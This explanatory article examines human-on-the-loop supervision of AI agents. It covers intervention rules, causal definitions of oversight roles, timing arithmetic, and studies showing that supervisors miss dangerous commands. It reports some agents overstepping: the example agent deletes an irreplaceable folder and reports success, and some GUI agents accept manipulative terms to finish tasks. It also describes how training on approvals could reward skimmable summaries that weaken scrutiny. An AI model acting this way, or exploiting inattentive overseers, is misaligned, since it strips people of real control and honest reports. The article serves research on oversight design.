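# Human-on-the-loop oversight of autonomous agents and whether one intervention rule fits all tasks

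## What human-on-the-loop supervision is

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an AI system or robot acts by default while a human supervisor can prevent, change or override what it does. In human-in-the-loop control, by contrast, nothing takes effect until a person contributes something, usually an approval. The practice goes back to the remotely controlled undersea machines of the 1970s, and the term spread through the debate about autonomous weapons. Today the subject is mostly AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by choosing their own actions. Because such an agent does not pause for approval, someone has to decide when the supervisor should step in. An organisation with many agents will want a written rule that specifies which signal, at what level, calls for which action. Whether a single rule can serve every kind of task depends partly on what the supervisor's position allows.

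In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer tells a software agent that the disk on a test server is 96 per cent full and asks it to get usage below 70 per cent. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the harness, which passes the model's requests to real tools and returns the results. The model requests a disk-usage command, which shows two large folders, one holding 40 gigabytes of old logs and the other, named export_2023, holding 210 gigabytes. The model requests deletion of the logs, measures again and finds the disk 88 per cent full. Neither the model nor the harness checks whether export_2023 exists anywhere else before the model requests its deletion too. The model measures again, finds the disk 46 per cent full and reports success. The whole attempt, from instruction to report, is one run.

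The engineer could have supervised the agent in several ways. The harness could have held each deletion until she typed "yes", or shown her each deletion and waited thirty seconds for her to object. She could have watched the commands as they ran and pressed a key to stop the run if needed. She could have read the log the next morning, too late to save the folder but in time to change the agent's permissions. Or she could have blocked the agent in advance from deleting anything outside the log directory.

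Real products mix these. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models (the harness), lists three common patterns. With pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before every action that might have serious consequences and asks for explicit confirmation. With post-execution review, the agent acts but shows a person the result before the work continues. With escalation triggers, the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halts and asks. Such a trigger is a simple monitor, a program that watches the agent and raises alarms or intervenes, and the human gets involved only when the monitor alerts them. On this account, autonomy is a setting of the harness that an operator can adjust per task and per tool, so the same model could be allowed to delete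 logs without asking but need approval for everything else.

### Where the role comes from

By the 1970s, divers were close to the limits of depth and skill, nobody could build a fully autonomous robot for underwater work, and operators steering a mechanical arm from the surface had to cope with turbid water, time delays and noise on the line. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the field with particular attention to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems". In supervisory control, a machine with sensors, motors and a computer decides and acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches from a distance and occasionally takes direct control or reprograms it.

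A manipulator that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT around then shows how close this already was to a modern agent run. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator pressed buttons to build a short program that gripped the nut with a set force, turned the hand through 180 degrees and pulled. If the arm felt resistance above a set level, the nut was still on, so the hand let go, turned back and tried again. Otherwise the program stopped. Nobody approved each half-turn, but the operator could take control at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button that froze everything until she signalled again.

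Sheridan and Verplank also proposed the scale they are mostly remembered for, ten levels of automation ranging from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but it was never meant to. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they split a system's work into four functions: taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so the disk agent might well have full freedom to read folders and very little to delete them.

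The loop terminology became prominent with autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted armed robots into three groups: those with a human in the loop, who must give the command before the robot uses force; those with a human on the loop, who can override the robot; and those with the human out of the loop. That same month, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, which required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify whether a person must approve each strike or only be able to stop one.

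The meanings of these terms have since shifted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, it meant a user who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a user whose interactions can train the model further. The phrase now covers all these roles, including people whom the weapons debate would have described as "on the loop".

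### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) start from this confusion, noting that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who repeatedly supplies labels requested by a learning system and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what the human's contribution causes instead of where the human stands.

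A human *H* is in the loop with respect to a decision process *P* if and only if, without *H*'s contribution, "no causal chain manifestation of P can effectively generate a decision output". A causal chain manifestation is one way the process can play out, and "decision" covers any output, including one that triggers an action. *H* is on the loop with respect to *P* if and only if two conditions hold. First, "all default causal chain manifestations of P effectively generate a decision output", where the default is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. Second, there is another manifestation in which an intervention by *H* prevents, modifies or overrides either the process itself or the output it would otherwise have produced. Both definitions add "and if, then because", which means that *H* has the role because these causal conditions hold, regardless of job title.

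Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot continue without her. They compare a human on the loop to a switch, because she can redirect the process, but it runs whether or not she intervenes.

The image shows what they find missing from the ten levels. What happens if the person does nothing changes sharply in the middle of the scale, though in the condensed form that Parasuraman and colleagues printed, each level seems to give the machine only a little more authority than the last.

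| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
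| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person if asked (8) or if it so decides (9) | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the effect of the human's silence from blocking an action to allowing it. If the engineer goes to lunch, an approval requirement leaves the disk full and export_2023 intact, whereas a thirty-second veto lets the agent delete export_2023 while she is away. Changing the length of the window doesn't turn one into the other. An engineer with a full day to object still has only a veto, and if she must click "yes" within half a second, the agent still needs her approval. Baum and Laux therefore call the step a change in kind, which can be tested by removing the human and checking whether the agent still acts.

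Moving from a gate to a switch also increases the need for an intervention rule. A switch doesn't prompt the supervisor for a decision every time, as a gate does, so the supervisor needs some reason to act now rather than a minute ago or not at all. An intervention rule states that reason. A person at a gate can manage without such a rule for longer.

The second half of the definition starts to matter at the top of the table. At level 10 the computer ignores the human, so she can't change anything and is off the loop entirely. Level 7, where she learns of an action only after it happens, is less clear-cut. If the agent takes only one action and it is irreversible, she has nothing left to correct, but in a run of two hundred actions she may learn of the third in time to intervene before the fourth.

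### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a company requires an engineer's signature on every deletion, and the engineer has signed four thousand in a row without opening one. She is still in the loop. The word "effectively" in the definition covers her case because no deletion can take effect without her signature, no matter how routinely she gives it.

Her colleague watches the commands scroll by all afternoon and doesn't intervene. Since nobody needs his consent, his presence has no causal effect on any deletion that day. His watching still certifies the outputs and changes what would have happened if one had been bad. Baum and Laux think this sort of vigilance makes up much of effective oversight. But an outside observer, even with the record of the run, couldn't tell whether he was vigilant and saw no reason to act or was asleep.

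When the supervisor presses the stop key, he becomes causally necessary for that particular result. Baum and Laux account for this by distinguishing the process from a single outcome. A human in the loop is necessary for every output, while a human on the loop is necessary only for the outputs that an intervention shapes. The two roles can look alike during an intervention, but they differ for outputs produced without one.

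Suppose the agent queues its deletions, and a person reviews the whole batch at five o'clock before any of them takes effect. Baum and Laux class review before release as real-time supervision with a delay, because an intervention can still arrive before the output counts. That seems right if the batch goes out at six unless somebody objects. If it goes out only once the reviewer has signed it, the reviewer is a gate, for the reasons given earlier about mandatory signatures. Their phrase, "decisions released only after batch review", fits either design, so classifying a real batch process requires knowing whether the batch still goes out when the reviewer is absent.

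A supervisory role applies to a particular process, so one driver can have several roles in the same car. Suppose the car asks her to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. She can't meaningfully supervise the emergency braking in real time, because no correction could arrive soon enough. But if she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range set by law, she exercises corrective influence in advance.

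Software agents make it harder to avoid classifying supervision action by action, as with the car. When an agent uses escalation triggers, some runs finish without any human contribution, so the supervisor is not in the loop for the run as a whole. Other runs hit a trigger and stall until she answers, so not every default run produces an output, and she is not on the loop either. Read strictly, the two definitions leave one of the most common agent designs in neither category. If we classify each action separately, she is in the loop for whatever the triggers catch and, if she is watching, on the loop for the rest. "Our agents run with a human on the loop" is therefore rarely a complete description of how they are supervised.

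### Before, during and after

Within the on-the-loop role Baum and Laux distinguish three modes by when the human acts.

Synchronous supervision is the classic form of human-on-the-loop oversight. A person watches operations as they happen and can intervene at once. The supervision is synchronous because the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes.

In asynchronous supervision, a person periodically reviews the system through daily logs or weekly audits, and can change its future behavior by adjusting parameters or having the developers retrain it. The engineer who reads the log the next morning cannot bring back export_2023, but she can make sure the agent never gets such a folder again. During a long run, a review can still affect the remaining actions, so one at the halfway mark comes too late for the first hundred actions but in time for the next hundred.

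Anticipatory supervision means setting constraints, authorisations or other limits before the system operates, as the engineer would by confining deletions to the log directory. Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux give three conditions that distinguish supervision from design. The human must be acting on a live process, after the provider has put the system into service. The constraint must apply to a specific deployment rather than to the system in general. Most important, the human must be able to observe how the system behaves and revise the constraint, because a limit that nobody can revisit is part of the design.

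Only the synchronous supervisor can change the current decision. The other two modes act on the process that will produce later decisions. In the reactive modes, the supervisor asks, "was this decision acceptable?", while in the anticipatory mode the supervisor sets limits beforehand and asks whether "the space of permissible decisions" is narrow enough. Baum and Laux suspect that the speed, opacity and scale of agents may make the reactive modes unworkable but not the anticipatory one, which is one reason to take rules set in advance seriously.

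### Holding the position and doing the job

Being on the loop doesn't make someone a good supervisor. A person who has never seen the agent before and is afraid to press the stop key still meets the definition. Baum and Laux therefore add a third definition, that of a human overseer, who has systematic preparation for the task and is in a position to watch operations consciously and intervene, if necessary, to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". They concede that "substantially" is hard to define, because nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

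Their main legal example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the human must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily), intervene, and disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Nearly all of these requirements are abilities, and clicking "approve" doesn't show that a person has any of them.

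The duty does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety law. Even after those dates, Article 14 probably won't apply to an agent that tidies disks, because the article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

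Baum and Laux conclude that a well-implemented on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal approval step that an older provision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, seems to call for. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally means that a human must take part in the decision. A clerk who confirms three hundred automated loan refusals a day takes part in every decision but may not have examined any of them. Article 14 requires the human's oversight to be effective.

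The conclusion is modest and, as stated, hard to deny. But the argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often clerks catch errors or supervisors pull the switch. It also compares a switch used well with a gate used badly. A supervisor who never pulls the switch protects a loan applicant no better than a clerk who signs every decision. Baum and Laux recognize this. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it, and they accept that moving from gate to switch may make effective oversight more difficult. How well people can sustain the attention that supervision requires is an empirical question, which their taxonomy was not meant to answer.

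Effectiveness also depends on whether the supervisor can still think independently of the system. In one of Baum and Laux's cases, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds, so she is properly on the loop. But after months of this, her own sense of which patients are in danger has grown out of the system's predictions, so even when she disagrees with it, she reasons in its terms. Baum and Laux call the arrangement precarious because an overseer needs a view at least partly independent of the system, and working with it for a long time erodes that independence.

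Anyone who both works inside the process and supervises it, as the driver of the car does, risks a similar loss. Where no second person is available, they suggest having an independent colleague review patterns at a higher level of the organisation, and building the system to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

### Is oversight on-the-loop by definition?

Baum and Laux go further than the causal distinction requires, holding that human oversight implies an on-the-loop role. To the extent that someone is overseeing, she is not a necessary link in the default chain. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for people who do oversight work, accepts this and adds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

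Many writers use the terms differently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs as complementary ways to provide oversight. The practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) see the difference as a matter of degree. Nearly all of them regard a human in the loop as today's default, and many expect a move to on-the-loop as trust builds. One, speaking of the energy industry, wants to "incrementally release the human". Baum and Laux say they did not survey the literature broadly, and they could reply that they are proposing a usage rather than reporting one. In that case, their definition can't show what a regulator should require.

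A gatekeeper who does her job poses a harder objection. Suppose the harness holds the deletion of export_2023 until the engineer approves it. She reads the request, looks for a second copy, finds none and refuses. She was prepared and watching, and she stepped in and prevented the loss. She therefore meets every condition in Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, unless "intervene" already means acting from outside the chain, which is the point in dispute. They answer that one person may hold both roles, in the loop as an actor and on the loop as an overseer. That distinction is useful for the driver of the car, who does different things at different times. But the engineer performed only one act, the refusal, and dividing it between two roles seems to change only how it is described.

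A critic can also object that on-the-loop supervision lets the work continue when the human isn't paying attention, whereas an approval gate would stop it. Many people would want the gate for irreversible actions for that reason alone. Sometimes the law also requires more than on-the-loop supervision. A practitioner in defence surveillance described national rules on human responsibility for lethal decisions that exclude on-the-loop designs, whatever the technology can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest form but also the slowest, and notes that it tends to become rubber-stamping as volume rises.

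The same work overstates the case when it calls approval of each action by an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists harnesses that ask before every risky command among the common patterns. The difficulty is that a person who gets hundreds of requests in an afternoon stops reviewing them carefully. So the critic is right that an attentive gatekeeper oversees, and Baum and Laux are right that an approval step alone doesn't guarantee oversight. Their causal test still holds, because whether the process runs without the human is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who counts as an overseer.

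The disagreement matters less than it seems for long runs, because most of an agent's actions will go ahead without anyone's approval either way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the supervisor of those actions needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. For example, deleting a 210-gigabyte folder from a nearly full test server is unusual, but it may have been exactly what the engineer wanted.

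## What a supervisor can notice and stop in time

Suppose the engineer did not want export_2023 deleted. She can save it only if she sees the deletion, recognises it as a mistake, has a way to stop or reverse it, and acts before it becomes irreversible. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrived at a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They say a supervisor must know enough about what the system can do, observe enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time.

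Any one of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. If the harness condenses the agent's commands into "removed old files", the engineer never sees the name of a folder she would have recognised. If the full name appears but she joined the team last week, she may not know that the folder is the only copy. If she does know, her stop key may only block the model's further requests, while the delete command it has already issued keeps running on the server. Even if she sees the name, knows the folder matters and has a key that kills the command, she may be away from her desk and return too late to use it.

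Supervisors can have trouble seeing what an agent does because they mostly see descriptions of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart. In the one attempt that went wrong, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

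The means to act are easier to supply, which may be why people sometimes assume they are enough. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agents that act on software and physical equipment, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A successful stop needs all four conditions, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones do, the supervisor stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the bad actions.

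### How often she has to look

Suppose a supervisor checks a run every 20 minutes, errors are equally likely at any moment, and each error stays reversible for 5 minutes. She can catch at most a quarter of the errors, those made in the last 5 minutes before a check, because earlier ones are already permanent when she looks. In general, if she checks every *T* minutes and errors stay reversible for *W* minutes, she can catch at most *W*/*T* of them when *W* is less than *T*, and potentially all of them otherwise.

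That quarter is an upper limit, since it assumes she understands the error and reverses it instantly. If she needs 2 minutes to work out what happened and undo it, only 3 of the 5 minutes are useful, and the limit drops to 15 per cent. If she also recognises only 60 per cent of the errors she looks at, she catches 9 per cent overall.

People don't check on a fixed schedule. If a supervisor checks at random, once every 20 minutes on average, she can catch at most $1-e^{-5/20}$, or about 22 per cent, of the problems that must be stopped within 5 minutes. This is only slightly worse than the 25 per cent she could catch by checking exactly every 20 minutes. The difference is much larger if she checks every 5 minutes on average. A strict schedule would then catch every problem, while random checks would catch at most 63 per cent, because some of the gaps are much longer than 5 minutes.

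The weakest assumption here is probably that errors are equally likely at any moment. An agent can spend half an hour harmlessly reading files, then delete, send or pay within a few seconds. One check just before a deletion is more useful than a dozen during the reading, which is a good reason to prefer escalation triggers to checks at fixed intervals. For an action such as sending an email to a customer, *W* is close to zero, so checking more often doesn't help and the engineer would need a gate or a limit set in advance.

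The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, or stretch of work before the agent hands back to the user, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who looks only when a turn ends typically returns within about 45 seconds, soon enough to reverse any error that stays reversible for 5 minutes. In a 45-minute turn, the same user can catch at most one such error in nine in time. Such long turns are rare, but each contains far more actions than a short one.

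### How many agents one person can supervise

More frequent looking uses up the supervisor's time, and she may have several agents running. Roboticists met this problem first. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. The number of robots that one person can handle, the fan-out, is then

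fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent that tidies log files can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the engineer's attention. During those 20 minutes, she can attend to five other agents like it for 4 minutes each, so she can supervise six in all.

The number of agents a supervisor can handle depends on the mix of tasks. Each log-tidying agent needs 4 minutes of her attention out of every 24, a sixth of her time. An agent that migrates a database might run alone for only 4 minutes before it needs another 4 of hers, which takes half her time, so two of those would keep her fully occupied. If she supervises one migration, she has time for three log-tidying agents, for a total of four. These four agents have an average neglect time of 16 minutes, and applying the formula to that average gives five agents, which is too many. With a fourth log-tidying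 agent, the group would need 70 minutes of her attention every hour.

Even the correct sum is optimistic, because it holds only if no two agents need her at once. It also leaves out the time she spends remembering what each agent was doing. If that takes 2 minutes per visit, her interaction time for log-tidying rises to 6 minutes and her fan-out falls from six to four.

A deeper problem with using the formula for safety is that neglect time reflects average performance, and an agent that performs well for an hour on average can still delete the wrong folder in its first minute. If errors become permanent after 5 minutes, the engineer has to return within that time, however competent the agent is. Her neglect time is then 5 minutes and her fan-out is 5 ÷ 4 + 1 = 2.25, which allows two agents.

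A model's time horizon is not a substitute for safe neglect time in the formula, because a model with a time horizon of several hours may still have a safe neglect time of zero. A 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that human completion time is a proxy for a task's difficulty, not a measure of how long an agent can safely run unattended. The tasks used to measure time horizons are also comparatively clean, and many deployments need a success rate far above 50 per cent.

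### What people miss when they watch machines

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people miss things even when they watch continuously. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) addressed the problem of wartime radar operators who failed to notice faint echoes late in a watch. He had people watch a blank dial for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the participants had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

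Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is an argument from industrial experience, not an experiment. It uses the finding that a person can't watch a quiet display attentively for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge also pointed out that taking over requires a feel for the current state of the process. Operators in process plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

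Supervisors notice fewer failures when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the automation was consistently reliable, participants became poor at noticing its failures, though they noticed them well when the gauges were their only job. What the researchers called complacency seems to be partly a reasonable decision to focus on the other tasks, because participants had learned that the gauges rarely needed attention.

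In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people perform after automation fails. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system whose authority ranged from none, through advice, to making every decision. When the system failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. The decline was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the shift from doing the task to watching it.

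*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, is the broadest summary. More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which AI agents already do.

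### From radar screens to agent logs

None of those people were supervising a software agent, and some of the differences make the engineer's job easier. Mackworth's double jump lasted a moment and left no trace, but a command stays in the log, so she can scroll back and find it while its effect is still reversible. She can also usually pause a run and spend an hour thinking, whereas a pilot who takes over has to keep the aircraft flying.

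Other differences make the supervisor's task harder. Mackworth's participants knew what they were looking for, but a wrong deletion looks like a right one until somebody asks whether a second copy exists. Most people who supervise agents are also trying to get other work done, whereas a radar operator's job was to watch. And an agent that fails usually carries on, with a plausible explanation of each step, instead of stopping. So the out-of-the-loop findings, which concern understanding, probably apply to agents better than the exact shape of Mackworth's curve does. The older research gives good reason to expect trouble with supervision, but we can't use it to predict how much.

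The closest equivalent to Mackworth's test for people supervising a software agent comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company is replacing most of its permission prompts with an automated classifier that reviews each action. As part of the evidence, it reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

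The design isolates recognition unusually well. Every tester could see the command, could reject it, and had unlimited time to decide, because the agent waits at a permission prompt. Three of the four conditions therefore held for everyone, and the 910 testers who approved the command either didn't read it, didn't understand it or didn't care. A supervisor on the loop has the same difficulties and may also intervene too late.

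The 13.6 per cent figure may not fully apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. Anthropic also reports that testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles Mackworth's decline, but each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who click through prompts fastest may be the most likely to reach the fiftieth.

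### People who supervise agents

Researchers have also observed people more closely in smaller studies. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at once: the pizza order, a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and a calculation of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes cause errors, so the counts are weak evidence of how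 often agents fail in general. But people still let errors through when they had a full log, screenshots, a live view and the power to take over.

Participants found the log wordy and repetitive. One said that without checking at once, "it's hard for me to go back". The researchers therefore tried other displays on twelve people, who judged whether an agent's answer to a finished task was correct. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. But a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step, which is easy to overlook when the display mostly shows the plan.

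The third study, again with twelve people, tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. If they hold up, the interface helps supervisors act in time but barely helps them recognize errors, and the extra confidence could lead them to stop looking sooner.

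Manipulative web design can also make supervision harder. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 kinds, such as boxes that are ticked in advance and fees that appear late. Agents alone often failed to notice the manipulation, and when their stated reasoning did mention it, they often went ahead anyway to finish the task. One agreed to personalised advertising because it thought the subscription required it. The researchers then let people watch the agent and pause, override or resume it at will. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulations but not all of them, and the supervisors' mental load rose while their attention narrowed. This is evidence that on-the-loop supervision helps somewhat, but that watching one part of a page closely can mean missing another.

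In everyday work, people are often unsure whether to watch an agent at all. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed twelve employees of a large technology company who use agents regularly, most of them several times a day. Ten said they often watch a run to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and watching often felt like wasted time. Eleven of the twelve switched to other work while they waited, and lost the context they needed when they came back. They also couldn't plan around the wait, because a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

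Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that points out decisions the agent has made without being told to. Sixteen people tried it while prototyping a web application and generating a video. They switched away less and noticed things they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished result. They also reported more mental effort. Sidecar directly supports recognition by showing the supervisor these choices instead of the whole log. The study did not test whether Sidecar helps people stop harmful actions.

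### Approvals and interruptions in ordinary use

Laboratory participants know they are being watched. Usage records cover far more people in their normal work, but seldom show whether an intervention was right. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

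Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if users who were permissive from the start were more likely to stay for 750 sessions. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

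*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, found a similarly low rate of interruption in Claude Code, between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns. But users pushed back on the agent's work after about 46 per cent of their prompts. So people object often, but mostly after the agent has finished its turn. That is usually soon enough for code in a repository, because the old version still exists, but not for a deleted folder or a payment.

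The same data suggest that frequent objections are not a reliable sign of good supervision. Users pushed back about equally often whether they wrote code with the agent or left all of it to the agent (vibe coding). Yet vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative work and 0.12 for people coding alone. Users may well have been objecting to problems they could see, such as a misplaced button, and vulnerabilities are seldom that visible.

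Permission records suggest that many users don't want permission prompts. According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but the 97 per cent alone can't establish this. Most of the commands are probably safe, so approving them is correct, and users can disagree with a plan over taste in a way they can't with a command to list files. Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't want the prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

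Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This is risky because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavier users hear of more incidents and also face more approval prompts. The survey relied on volunteers from social media and a paid panel, so 61 per cent is not an estimate for developers in general.

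When developers were asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, they wanted reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The last two properties correspond closely to conditions for intervention, because a supervisor can see what an observable agent does and has longer to act when the agent is reversible. Neither property would help her recognise a mistake, which is what people were worst at in the experiments.

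### Does supervising make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem that goes beyond occasional inattention. In their account, a user of today's agents has to pursue her own goal while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating harm, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She responds with shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. Because she does less of the underlying work, she loses the skills and the understanding of the situation that she needs to spot mistakes, and she then relies on shortcuts even more.

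They add that the agents themselves could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by what users approve. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count her approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as there is a gap between what people approve and what is correct. The 910 testers who approved a dangerous command suggest that the gap can be large.

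Critics can accept that people supervise agents badly but deny that supervising harms them. Their best reply is probably that people are learning a new skill, much as they once learned how far to trust a search engine. They stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless and save their attention for plans, results and odd behaviour. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which fits this account at least as well as it fits decline. Much of the evidence that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi offer for lasting harm comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, including a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

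They reply that the comparison with search engines fails because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Some critics expect better logs and explanations to solve the problem, but they respond that these help only partly, since they still depend on a reader with the skill and energy to question them. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better display made supervisors faster and more confident but hardly more accurate, which gives that response some support.

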